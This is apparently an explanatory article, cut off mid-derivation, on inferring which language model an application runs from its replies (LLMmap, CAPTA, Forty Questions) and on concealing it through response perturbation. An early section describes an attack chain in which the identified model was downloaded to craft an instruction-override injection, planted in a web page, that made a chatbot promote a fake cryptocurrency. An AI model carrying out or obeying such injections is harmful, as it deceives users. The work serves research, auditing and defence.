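# Inferring which model a system runs from its responses, and concealing it

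## The attacker's question and why the answer matters

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Most people use one through an application that a company has built on it, such as a customer-service chatbot, search assistant or coding tool, and the company often does not disclose which model it chose. Fingerprinting means identifying the model from how the application behaves, without access to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). Attackers use fingerprinting to choose and prepare attacks. Customers use it to check that they are getting the model they paid for, and some operators look for ways to defeat it.

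In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) staged an attack on a chatbot running on their own machines. The chatbot combined HuggingChat, an open-source chat interface that can search the web, with Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, a Microsoft model whose weights anyone can download. It also had a randomly chosen system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's messages. The attacker did not know which model the chatbot used and could only type into the chat box and read the replies. After eight questions, a classifier compared the replies with stored records of many models and ranked the five closest, with the correct model first. The attacker then downloaded a copy of that model, used it to compute text that would override the chatbot's instructions, and planted the text in a web page. When a user's search retrieved the page, the chatbot promoted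 a made-up cryptocurrency. This was one run against one model, so it shows that the steps can work together but not how often they would succeed.

### The set-up

The attacker starts with a candidate set, which is the list of models the application might be running, and some belief about how likely each one is. Public information can shorten the list. For example, Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reported that the US chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, had named Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok as the models behind the federal government's new chatbot. An outsider would still have to infer which of these two model families produced a particular answer.

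An attacker who can only send queries and read responses has black-box access. White-box access, as *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines it, adds internal information such as weights, gradients or activations. Pasquini and colleagues write the black-box case as

O(q) = o, with o ~ s(M(q)).

Here q is the query, o is the response, M is the unknown model, and ~ means that the response is a random draw. The prompting configuration, s, consists of the system prompt, the sampling settings that control how random the output is, and any surrounding software. That software might retrieve documents and add them to the query, or instruct the model to reason in steps. The attacker is trying to identify M without knowing s.

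The main technical difficulty is that one model can answer the same question in many ways under different configurations, and two models can answer it alike. A probe is a query sent to tell candidate models apart. If d measures the distance between responses, a good probe q should therefore make d(M(q), M′(q)) large on average across pairs of different models M and M′, and d(s(M(q)), s′(M(q))) small on average across pairs of configurations s and s′ of the same model M.

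In active fingerprinting the observer sends chosen probes, while in passive fingerprinting the observer reads responses to queries that other people wrote. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, call these "static" and "dynamic" respectively, and point out that the passive observer can work where nobody can reach the model directly, but can't ask targeted questions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, add a harder case they call blind, in which the observer sees none of the model's text, only the effects of its actions on another computer.

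The formula also assumes that the application runs a single model, which is often false. Bhardwaj and Mishra describe support chatbots that route easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, systems in which one model rewrites another's output, and operators who replace the model every few months. In such cases, "which model is it?" may have several right answers, or an answer that changes over time.

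Classifiers for this task are either closed-set or open-set. A closed-set classifier must choose one of the models it was trained on, so it returns a name even if the true model is not among them. LLMmap's closed-set classifier covers 42 model versions and is right about 95% of the time. An open-set classifier can handle models it was not trained on. LLMmap's open-set version converts a set of responses into a vector and finds the nearest one in a database. To add a newly released model, the user queries it and stores the resulting vector, with no retraining. Another check can reject a model that resembles nothing in the database.

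### Why asking does not settle it

The obvious first probe is to ask the model what it is. Security testers do something similar, called banner grabbing, with network services, many of which return their software name and version to anyone who connects. Pasquini and colleagues tried asking language models directly and concluded that this was unreliable.

Only a small share of the tested models could name themselves, and most of those gave just a family name such as Llama or Phi. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Many others gave a wrong name. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct answered that it was GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind, and one of Google's Gemma models named Jasper and GPT-3. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and openchat_3.5 both identified themselves as OpenAI models. This usually happens because developers fine-tune their models on text written by other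 companies' models, most often OpenAI's, and the models learn the wrong name from that text.

Those models are now old, but the fault has not disappeared. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models attributed themselves to the wrong developer at least once, again most often to OpenAI. *CAPTA* (2026) found that some models name themselves correctly while others consistently give the same wrong identity. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, through role play, hypothetical stories and images, and counted how often each model flatly claimed a false one. The rates ran from 0% to 82%. Models may be improving, since the rate for Moonshot's Kimi fell from 61% in version K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and the rate for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus fell from 74% in version 3.5 to 14% in 3.6. The questions were meant to trip the models up, and another language model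 judged the answers without human annotation, so the rates are probably higher than a plain question would produce. Krishna and Jain assumed that models handle the plain question adequately.

Even a correct answer tends to be too coarse for an attacker who needs a particular version. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials but never their exact model name. Asking a model which model wrote a given text does not help either. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), accuracy on that task was near the 10% expected from guessing, and only four or five models ever picked themselves.

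The operator can also give the model a false name in the system prompt, and the user can't tell from the reply whether the name came from there or from training. Bhardwaj and Mishra automated the questioning, with one model generating questions, a second scoring the replies and a third extracting a name. The extracted name was correct 31.6% of the time.

The best evidence on the other side comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling services. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built decoy services that would not open a session until the visiting agent stated which model it ran on. Across 15 models, agents gave the true name at some point in 89% of runs and a false one in 32%. In one run, an agent driven by Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names, and the correct name appeared once. But the false names were mostly retired models and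 placeholders, so discarding those and taking the first remaining name identified the right model in 89% of runs. If someone instructs the agent to use a false name, the stated names are no longer useful, and the investigator has to infer the model from how the agent writes.

A wrong answer can still help identify a model. Phi-3-mini answers GPT-4 while the larger Phi-3-medium answers Phi, so the question distinguishes two closely related models even though one answer is false. Pasquini and colleagues kept questions of this kind in their set of probes for that reason, and found that asking who created the model was more robust to different system prompts than asking its name. Planting a false name therefore stops an attacker who takes the reply at face value, but does much less against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and adjusts the probes or the classifier to it.

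### What an attacker does with the answer

Identifying the model mainly helps an attacker by letting them practise away from the target application. Many attacks on language models begin with an automated search, in which a program tries many slightly different inputs and keeps those that come closest to producing the forbidden output. Running this search against the target application is slow and conspicuous, since the operator can limit the number of queries and watch for odd ones.

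If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights, the attacker can download it and search for an attack on their own machines. Having the weights also makes the search more efficient, because the attacker can compute gradients, which indicate how each change to the input would shift the output. If the model is proprietary, the attacker can buy access to the vendor's programming interface and run the search there. Either way, the target's operator sees only the few fingerprinting queries and the finished attack, though the vendor of a proprietary model may notice the search.

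All of this depends on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works on another. Identification is meant to let the attacker practice on the same model the target uses, but the attacker's copy still lacks the target's system prompt and surrounding software, so an attack that works on the copy may fail in the application. Hiding the model also protects very little if the attacker can do nearly as well by skipping identification and sending an attack that works on many models.

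Some weaknesses are specific to particular model versions, so an attacker who knows the version doesn't have to search for them. Pasquini and colleagues mention glitch tokens, rare fragments of text that produce erratic output in models trained on too few examples of them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that generated text can also reveal which program is serving the model, because hardware and software components leave small numerical traces in the text. Researchers had recently disclosed critical vulnerabilities in two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, so an attacker who identifies the program knows which published flaws to try.

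### The precedent of operating systems

Network attackers have similarly identified operating systems from their network traffic for decades. Roy, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling*, describe reconnaissance as the step in which an attacker learns what machines and software a network contains before choosing how to break in. The tool nmap does this actively by sending packets, some of them malformed, and matching details of the replies against a database to which its users contribute. The tool p0f only listens to passing traffic. Defenders have responded by disguising the operating system, setting up decoy machines and changing the network's configuration over time, and most proposals for hiding a language model have a counterpart in that list. The comparison is limited, however, because a language model is identified by its answers, which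 are the product. The details that identify an operating system, such as the order of flags in a packet header or the way it numbers packets, are incidental, so vendors could agree on one convention and every machine would work as before. Pasquini and colleagues infer that no practical defence is likely to hide a model fully while keeping it useful. Their argument gives good reason to expect that concealment will reduce quality, but it does not establish by how much, or whether partial concealment might reduce it only slightly.

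### Who wants to know and who wants to hide it

Paying customers, like attackers, want to know which model a system runs. Many buy access through aggregators and resellers, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that they have no technical means of confirming that the advertised model is the one answering. Their task is easier than the attacker's in one respect, because the seller has named a model and they only have to test that claim. *Forty Questions* (2026) adds buyers who suspect that a vendor's model derives from another laboratory's, and users who want to know whether the model behind a familiar name has changed. Companies that forbid some models also need to identify models from the logs of applications their staff use.

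Investigators are the third group. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, the defenders may want to know which model drove it, while the attacker tries to conceal it. In one campaign that Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues describe, the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek, but only because the attacker had left session logs exposed. Regulators may also want to know which model handles users' prompts. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, relayed a report that China's internet regulator was examining accusations that the two companies had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude.

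People who conceal a model also have mixed motives. Some operators want to deny attackers the advantages described above. A firm may be protecting a trade secret, either its choice of supplier or an unreleased product. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, describes Ox Alpha, a model offered free on the marketplace OpenRouter by an anonymous provider that kept every prompt. A dishonest reseller hides the model because the customer is paying for a better one. *One Token Is Enough* reports an endpoint sold as a proprietary flagship whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. The same techniques work for all of these parties, so a defence that prevents an attacker from identifying the model will usually also prevent an honest customer from checking it.

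## How belief about the model is updated, response by response

An attacker, a customer and an investigator who question an unknown model all do the same calculation. Each starts with a belief about which candidate model is running and uses Bayes' rule to revise it after every response.

### Bayes' rule for a list of candidates

Suppose the candidate set contains M models, and let b(i) be the attacker's belief that model i is running, so that the beliefs add up to 1. For each probe the attacker also needs p(o | i), the probability that model i gives response o. Statisticians call this the likelihood, and the attacker can estimate it beforehand by sending the probe to each candidate many times and counting the responses. After the attacker sees o, the new belief in model i is

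b′(i) = b(i) p(o | i) / Σⱼ b(j) p(o | j).

The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The new belief in each candidate is therefore proportional to the old belief times the likelihood.

For example, suppose an attacker initially considers three candidate models, A, B and C, equally likely. The attacker has one probe and sorts the responses to it into three classes. Model A gives classes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for model B, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for model C. The attacker sends the probe four times and sees classes 1, 1, 2 and 1.

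| Response | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Class 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Class 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Class 2 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Class 1 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

Belief in A falls at the third response, which is class 2. A candidate gains belief only if its probability for the observed response is higher than the average over all candidates, weighted by current belief. For class 2, that average is 0.32 and A's probability is 0.30. Model B gives class 2 slightly more often than A, so some belief moves from A to B. The ratio of belief in A to belief in C does not change, because both give class 2 with probability 0.30.

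### Evidence as a running sum

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For two candidates, the log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's beliefs in them, and each response changes it by a fixed amount:

log [b′(A)/b′(B)] = log [b(A)/b(B)] + log [p(o | A)/p(o | B)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the example, a class 1 response adds 0.69 nats in favour of A over B, class 2 subtracts 0.29, and class 3 subtracts 1.10. The four responses add up to 1.79 nats, or odds of 6 to 1 for A over B. For A over C, they add up to 5.38 nats, or odds of 216 to 1. The order of the responses doesn't affect either total.

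The average gain per response, when A is the true model, is

D(A‖B) = Σₒ p(o | A) log [p(o | A)/p(o | B)].

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from A to B. It is zero if the two candidates respond with identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.3 × 0.29 − 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.22 nats. In a review of the field, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff (1973) described the divergence as measuring how fast the probability of a false hypothesis falls towards zero. The divergence from A to C is 0.90 nats, so if A is running, the attacker rules out C about four times as fast as B. A defender who adds noise to the responses lowers the divergences and slows the attacker down.

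Four average responses from A would have given 0.88 nats against B, so the run in the table gave more evidence than usual. If outside information, such as public reports, makes A nine times as likely as B before any probing, it adds log 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, as much as ten average responses.

Some working tools use this sum directly. *Forty Questions* asks a model everyday questions such as "Name a bird", adds up the log-likelihoods of its one-word answers under each of 94 candidates, and picks the candidate with the highest total. In a comparison on 66 of the questions, this method identified the exact model from 40 answers 92% of the time. On the same data, comparing answer distributions by a distance measure achieved 65%, and counting matches with each model's most common answer achieved 76%. Counting matches ignores a model's occasional unusual answers, which provide much of the evidence. When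 the same likelihood method was used to check models served by commercial providers, 92 endpoints matched their claimed models. For these, the claimed model's median lead over its nearest rival was 1.6 nats per question, which multiplies the odds in its favour by about five with each question. Other tools train a classifier on recorded responses, which approximates the same posterior belief without an explicit formula for the likelihoods.

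### When to stop asking

Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, apply this framework to language models, with theorems and proofs but no experiments. Under their stopping rule, the attacker continues until the belief in some candidate reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the error the attacker will accept, and then names that candidate.

This limits the error because, when the attacker stops, the probability that the named candidate is wrong equals 1 minus the belief in it, which is at most δ. Since this holds for every run that stops, it also holds on average over all runs. The bound applies however the attacker chose the probes, provided that the prior and the likelihoods are correct and the attacker eventually stops. It is also an average over the candidates, so a model with a prior probability of 1% could be misnamed every time without pushing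 the overall error above 5%.

For a 5% error in the example, the attacker needs odds of about 19 to 1 over the remaining rivals, or 2.94 nats. When A is running, ruling out B at 0.22 nats per response takes roughly 13 responses. Lowering the error to 1% requires 4.6 nats, and 0.1% requires 6.9. Each tenfold cut in the error takes about the same number of additional responses, here ten or eleven.

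This kind of rule goes back to the Second World War, when Abraham Wald worked on quality control for industry. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave the theory for choosing between two hypotheses with a single source of observations. The tester keeps a running log-likelihood ratio and stops when it crosses an upper or a lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

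*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to decide which of several language models to consult on a yes-or-no question and when to stop. It shows that stopping at a given posterior error amounts to setting limits on the log-likelihood ratio, and that the evidence required grows as the logarithm of 1 divided by the error. When each response carries little information, the best plan that fixes the number of queries in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential plan.

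A fingerprinting attacker could also expect to save some questions, because some models are much easier to recognise than others. *CAPTA*, which identifies the model behind an AI agent from its answers to multiple-choice questions, reached 99% accuracy on Claude-Opus-5 with one question but needed 21 for Grok-4.6, which it confused with Grok-4.5. If an attacker always asks 21 questions, most of them are unnecessary when the model is easy to recognise.

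### Which probe to send next

Wald's tester had only one kind of observation. An attacker has many possible probes, and the best one depends on which candidates are still plausible. Das and Gupta score a probe by its expected information gain,

IG(b, a) = Σᵢ b(i) D(Pᵢ ‖ P̄),

where Pᵢ is candidate i's response distribution on probe a and P̄ is the average of these distributions, weighted by belief. This equals the expected fall in the attacker's uncertainty, measured as entropy. Entropy is highest when all candidates are equally likely and reaches zero when one of them is certain.

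Suppose the attacker in the example gets a second probe with only two possible answers. A and C both give the first answer with probability 0.7, and B gives it with probability 0.3. At the start, the original probe is the better choice, with an expected gain of 0.14 nats against 0.07, because the new probe cannot distinguish A from C. After the four responses in the table, the new probe is the better choice, with an expected gain of 0.04 nats against 0.03, because C is now very unlikely and the new probe is better at separating A from B.

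CAPTA uses the same quantity, also known as mutual information, to build its questions in advance. When asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red in all 20 trials, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue in all 20. This question separates the two pairs but can't distinguish the models within each pair. CAPTA improves its questions by removing answer options, partly according to how much information the answers give about the model. Across 30 questions, this raised the average information from 42% to 65% of the maximum, and the average accuracy of a single question from 47% to 67% among seven models.

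Das and Gupta do not claim that choosing the probe with the largest expected gain is optimal. The rule considers only the next probe, and a probe that gains less now may make a better one possible later. In his review, Chernoff makes the same objection to an earlier version of the rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley had suggested. He notes that the earlier version is optimal in the long run only in special symmetric problems.

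Chernoff had proposed a different rule in 1959, in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (reprinted in 1992). At each step, the tester finds the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and picks the experiment, or random mixture of experiments, that best separates it from its alternatives. The best choice makes the smallest average divergence from any alternative as large as possible. For an attacker who currently favours A in the example, the best mixture uses the original probe a third of the time and the two-answer probe the rest. This mixture accumulates evidence against both B and C at 0.30 nats per response, compared with 0.22 against B for the original probe alone.

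Chernoff proved the procedure asymptotically optimal for a finite number of hypotheses, and Albert (1961) extended the result to infinitely many in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*. This means that as the tester demands ever smaller errors, the ratio of the procedure's cost to the lowest possible cost approaches one. This result is of limited use for judging short tests. Early on, a hypothesis may lead only because of one or two chance results, and the tester then concentrates on experiments that reveal little. Chernoff reports simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot in which an approximate version of the information-gain rule did better than his own procedure at error rates of around 5%. An attacker limited to ten or twenty queries is in a similar position, which is a practical reason to use information gain despite the missing proof.

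Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, address the weak early stage with a two-phase policy. Until belief in some hypothesis passes a threshold above one half, the tester chooses actions that separate all pairs of hypotheses. After that, the tester switches to Chernoff's rule and tests the leading hypothesis against the rest. One lower limit they prove on the number of observations is the initial uncertainty divided by the most information that one observation can give. If the list of hypotheses is long and a wrong answer carries a smaller penalty than the observations needed to avoid it, the best policy is to guess without testing. An attacker who loses little from a failed attempt may be in that situation.

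### A guarantee on the number of queries

Das and Gupta also prove an upper limit on how many queries an attacker needs. They reduce each response to one of K categories and define the separation of two candidates on a probe as the sum of the absolute differences between their category probabilities. Separation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no category in common. On the original probe in the example it is 0.6 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 1.0 between A and C. If for every pair of candidates the attacker has some probe with a separation of at least η, then the attacker can identify the model with error at most δ in no more than

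(M − 1) × ⌈(8/η²) log((M − 1)/δ)⌉

queries, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

The proof uses a knockout tournament. To compare two candidates, the attacker takes a probe that separates them by at least η. Some set of categories must then have total probabilities that differ between the two by at least η/2. For A and B in the example, this set is class 1, which A gives with probability 0.6 and B with 0.3. The attacker sends the probe n times, records how often the response falls in the set, and picks the candidate whose probability is on the same side of the midpoint (0.45 here) as the observed frequency. The choice is wrong only if the observed frequency misses its true value by at least η/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent observations strays far from its mean, this happens with probability at most exp(−nη²/8).

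The winner of each comparison faces the next candidate on the list, so the tournament has M − 1 comparisons rather than one for every pair. Comparisons before the true model enters cannot eliminate it, because their winner still has to face it. It must then win at most M − 1 comparisons, so the probability that it loses any of them is at most (M − 1) exp(−nη²/8). The n in the formula is just large enough to reduce this bound to δ. This guarantee holds for each candidate individually, whatever the prior, unlike the stopping rule's.

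For the three-candidate example with a 5% error, the limit is 164 queries, but the attacker who updates beliefs needs only about 13 on average when A is running. For 42 models, a separation of 0.5 and a 5% error, each comparison takes 215 queries, so 41 comparisons take 8,815. LLMmap needs only eight queries for a list of the same length, at a similar error rate.

Much of this gap comes from the tournament, which uses each response in only one comparison. Bayes' rule uses every response to update all the candidates at once. If a single probe separated all 42 models by at least 0.5, the attacker could reuse the same 215 responses in every comparison, which would lower the proof's limit from 8,815 responses to 215. The proof also treats every pair as equally hard to separate as the hardest one, but most pairs of real models are much easier.

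Reducing responses to categories also discards information. A paragraph of free text differs between models in vocabulary, formatting, length and content, but the tournament uses only whether the response fell in one set of categories. Forty-two equally likely candidates amount to 3.7 nats of uncertainty, and a response with three possible classes can supply at most 1.1 nats. Naghshvar and Javidi's lower limit therefore implies that, with a 5% error allowed, any strategy restricted to such responses needs at least about three queries on average. The number an attacker needs in practice could lie anywhere between three and several thousand, depending on how different the candidates are, and only measurement can narrow that range.

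### Building a set of probes

Das and Gupta distinguish building probes from using them. Writing a family of prompts or building a simulated task for an agent costs money once, before the attacker contacts the target, so they look for the cheapest collection of probes that separates every pair of candidate models by at least η.

Choosing which groups of probes to use is a weighted set cover problem. The task is to cover every pair of candidates, 861 pairs for 42 models, at the lowest total cost. Each group has a cost and covers the pairs it separates by at least η. In the three-candidate example, the original probe covers all three pairs at η = 0.6 but only the pair A and C at η = 0.8. The two-answer probe separates the other two pairs by 0.8, so using both probes covers all three pairs at η = 0.8 and lowers the guaranteed limit from 164 queries to 94. For large collections, the attacker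 can use an approximate solver, which weakens the guarantee on the construction cost by the solver's approximation factor.

Many different sets of questions may work about equally well. *Forty Questions* chose questions one at a time, each time adding the one that most raised the probability of the true model. Ten questions chosen this way, with two answers each, identified 81% of models, against 67.5% for ten random questions. But when it ran the selection separately on two halves of the data, only four of the first ten questions were the same. A defender who blocked a few well-known probes would therefore leave an attacker with many others that work.

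The attacker doesn't know the true separations and has to estimate them from calibration samples, which are responses collected from known copies of the candidates. No finite sample can settle whether a separation is just above or just below a threshold. Das and Gupta therefore use two thresholds, η₋ and η₊, and ask only that the procedure keep every pair separated by η₊ and accept none separated by less than η₋. Pairs in between can go either way. If the difference between the thresholds is g, the number of samples needed for each candidate on each probe is

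n = ⌈(16/g²) (K log 2 + log(2mA/β))⌉,

where m is the number of pairs, A the number of probes and β the permitted probability that calibration fails.

The calibration formula gives 5,843 samples per model and probe, or almost two million in total, for 42 models, eight probes, three categories, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 and a 5% chance of failure. Practical tools collect far fewer. CAPTA uses 50 per model and question. In its tests with five questions, accuracy was 96.1% with 30 samples, 97.4% with 50 and 98.2% with 95. *Forty Questions* uses six to eight. Like the limit on queries, the formula covers the worst case, so an attacker who accepts an occasional mistake can collect far fewer samples than it specifies.

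### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation so far gives correct beliefs only if the attacker knows each candidate's response probabilities, the responses are independent, and the true model is on the list. None of these conditions holds exactly for a deployed application.

**The prompting configuration is unknown.** The likelihoods depend on it, so the Bayesian remedy is to average over the configurations that the operator might be using, weighting each by its probability. The attacker has to average the likelihood of the whole sequence of responses, because the configuration normally stays the same from one query to the next:

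p(o₁, …, oₙ | i) = Σₛ w(s) p(o₁ | i, s) × … × p(oₙ | i, s).

Averaging over possible system prompts separately for each response can give the wrong answer. Suppose model A runs under one of two equally likely system prompts. Its class probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 under the first and 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15 under the second, which average to the same 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as before. If the application uses the second prompt, an attacker who works with these averages sees the evidence for A over B fall by an average of 0.017 nats per response, and slowly becomes convinced that the model is B. For an attacker who averages the probabilities of whole sequences of responses, the evidence for A grows by 0.064 nats per response in the long run. This attacker identifies A correctly, but needs close to 60 responses instead of 13 to reach odds of 19 to 1.

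Experiments show a similar loss. In *Forty Questions*, a one-line generic system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points when the reference answers came from models without one, and a short invented persona lowered it by 9 to 16. When Claude-Sonnet-5 ran inside OpenClaw, an agent program that adds a warning about untrusted external content, CAPTA's accuracy on it was 67% with ten answers and 96.5% with 30. More responses help as long as the true model remains the closest match on average. If the configuration has moved its responses closer to another candidate's, as in the example above, more responses make the attacker more confident in the wrong model.

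**Turns in one conversation depend on each other.** Das and Gupta assume that each probe starts from a fresh context. In a continuing chat, the model can see its earlier answers and may repeat them. If the target in the example gives class 1 and then repeats it three times, an attacker who treats the four responses as independent reaches a belief of 0.94 in A. The repeats add no information, so the correct figure is still 0.60. Chernoff's review describes the same problem in medical diagnosis, where repeating a test on the same patient only helps correct measurement error.

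*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to estimate how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an observer needs to tell which of two language models predicts text better. It acknowledges that words can depend on others arbitrarily far back, which breaks the test's assumptions. The exact remedy is to use the probability of each response given everything before it, but calibrating this requires samples for every possible history. Opening a new conversation for each probe is simpler, as is asking the same probes in the same order during calibration and attack. Identification can still work when responses depend on earlier ones. When CAPTA asked its questions one after another and kept the earlier answers in view, it identified all seven test models after three rounds of ten questions.

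**The likelihoods are estimates.** If a candidate never gave some response during calibration, its estimated probability is zero, and a single such response would eliminate the candidate permanently. Tools avoid this by adding a small number to every count. The size of that number is a judgement call, and it strongly affects confidence. Suppose one candidate gave an answer in all six of its calibration samples and another never gave it. Adding 0.1 to each count makes the answer 61 times as likely under the first candidate as under the second, while adding 1 makes it only 7 times as likely. *Forty Questions* found that 0.01 and 0.1 gave the same accuracy and that 1 lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The ranking of candidates is therefore fairly robust, but the attacker should not read the odds literally. In one blinded test the true model came third, 5.9 nats behind the leader,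 which would imply odds of about 365 to 1 against the correct answer.

**The true model is not on the list.** Bayes' rule over a fixed list is a closed-set method, so as responses accumulate, belief settles on the candidate with the smallest divergence from the true model, even if that candidate fits badly. Suppose the application in the example runs a fourth model, D, which gives class 2 with probability 0.8 and the other classes with probability 0.1 each. After 20 typical responses, 16 of them in class 2, the attacker's belief in B is 99% because A and C fit even worse than B does. Yet B would produce 16 or more class 2 responses out of 20 only about three times in ten thousand.

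Real cases are likely to involve related models. Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 and has not said which model it is based on. *Forty Questions* found that Palmyra's answers were closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which led the next candidate by 2.3 nats per question. If Palmyra were not on an attacker's list, the odds in favour of Qwen over the next candidate would grow about tenfold with each question. Identifying a close relative may be nearly as useful for choosing an attack as identifying the model itself, but it would mislead a customer who wants to know exactly what is running.

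One remedy is open-set rejection, in which CAPTA rejects even the best candidate if its fit falls short of a threshold. With 20 known models and 5 unknown ones, a threshold meant to wrongly reject 5% of known models caught 90% of the unknown ones. A stricter threshold, meant to wrongly reject 10%, caught 94.5% but reduced correct identification of known models from 95% to 90%. Another remedy is to add a catch-all candidate. In the example, if this candidate gives equal weight to every possible set of class probabilities, the 20 responses from D favour it over B by about 43 to 1.

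A customer who only wants to test a provider's claim does not need to list alternative models. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) compares a service's replies with those of a local copy of the advertised model, choosing prompts as it goes and learning during the audit which differences matter. This also works when the provider runs more than one model, for example by sending 30% of queries to a cheaper one. In one set of tests, the three scoring methods that learned during the audit detected the substitution in every run, after 78 to 130 queries. Detection shows that the advertised model is not answering every query, but does not identify the substitute.

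## What theory says about hiding the model

An operator who wants to conceal a model can alter its responses before users see them, for example by substituting random answers or having a second model reword every reply. This is called response perturbation, and it slows identification by making the candidate models' response probabilities more similar.

### Altering the responses

The basic result is the data-processing inequality. If the alteration depends on the response, and perhaps on random choices, but not on which model wrote the response, then the altered response cannot, on average, reveal more about the model than the original would have. An attacker who had the originals could apply the same alteration to them and learn anything the altered responses reveal.

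The inequality does not guarantee that an alteration hides anything. If the operator swaps classes 1 and 3 in every response, an attacker who knows about the swap can reverse it and lose no information. The inequality also does not cover alterations that depend on the model. If only operators of model A use a filter that deletes phrases A uses often, the absence of those phrases may itself be evidence of A.

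An attacker can also get information from the number of input tokens billed, which rewording the replies does not change. *Forty Questions* describes a service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Those counts exactly match Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Llama 4 Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21.

If the operator in the example with candidates A, B and C replaces half of all responses with a class drawn uniformly at random, each class has half its old probability plus one sixth. Model A's probabilities change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, and model B's from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.32, 0.37 and 0.32. If the attacker sees the same four responses as before (classes 1, 1, 2 and 1), the attacker's belief in A reaches only 0.68.

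| Share of responses replaced | Belief in A after four responses | Separation of A and B | Average responses to reach 19 to 1 for A over B | Guaranteed query limit at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.6 | 13 | 164 |
| Half | 0.68 | 0.3 | 56 | 656 |
| Nine tenths | 0.41 | 0.06 | 1,400 | 16,396 |

Replacing half the responses with random ones halves the separation. The query limit is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the separation, so it rises fourfold. As long as some of the original responses get through, the candidates still differ, and an attacker who can keep querying will eventually identify the model. Honest users get the random responses too, so replacing nine tenths of all responses would make most applications worthless.

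These figures assume an adaptive attacker who has allowed for the noise. An attacker who still uses the original probabilities does much worse. When A is running and half its responses are random, this attacker's evidence for A over B falls by an average of 0.006 nats per response, so the attacker slowly drifts towards believing the wrong model is running. In this example, the attacker could easily avoid the mistake by counting how often each class appears, because class 1 is the most common response only if A is running, whatever share of responses the operator replaces.

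Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, treated the choice of alteration as an optimisation problem. In their scheme the operator may alter the query as well as the response, and chooses the alterations that minimise

(average divergence of the altered service from the original) + β₁ I(X; X̃) + β₂ I(Y; Ỹ).

Here X is the user's query, X̃ is the altered query that the model receives, Ỹ is the model's response and Y is the response the user receives. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the operator values secrecy. If both are zero, the best choice is to leave the service unchanged. If either grows without limit, Y no longer depends on X, which hides the model well but makes it useless.

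Wang and colleagues were concerned with someone who rebuilds a model from its responses, so their formula penalises all the information that gets through. An operator who only wants to hide which model is running can let through content that every candidate would have given, because it does not help to identify any of them. Altering queries carries a small risk that the reworded query will distinguish the candidates better than the attacker's own, although it can't do better than the best available probe.

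### A guarantee for every response

A stricter approach borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data. The operator promises that no response is much likelier under one candidate than under another. For every probe, every response o and every pair of candidates i and j,

p(o | i) ≤ e^ε p(o | j),

where ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0 all the candidates respond with identical probabilities.

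By Bayes' rule, a response multiplies the odds of i over j by p(o | i)/p(o | j), which the guarantee keeps to at most e^ε. After n responses, the odds have grown by a factor of at most e^(nε). To go from even odds to 19 to 1, the attacker needs e^(nε) ≥ 19, so

n ≥ log(19)/ε ≈ 2.94/ε.

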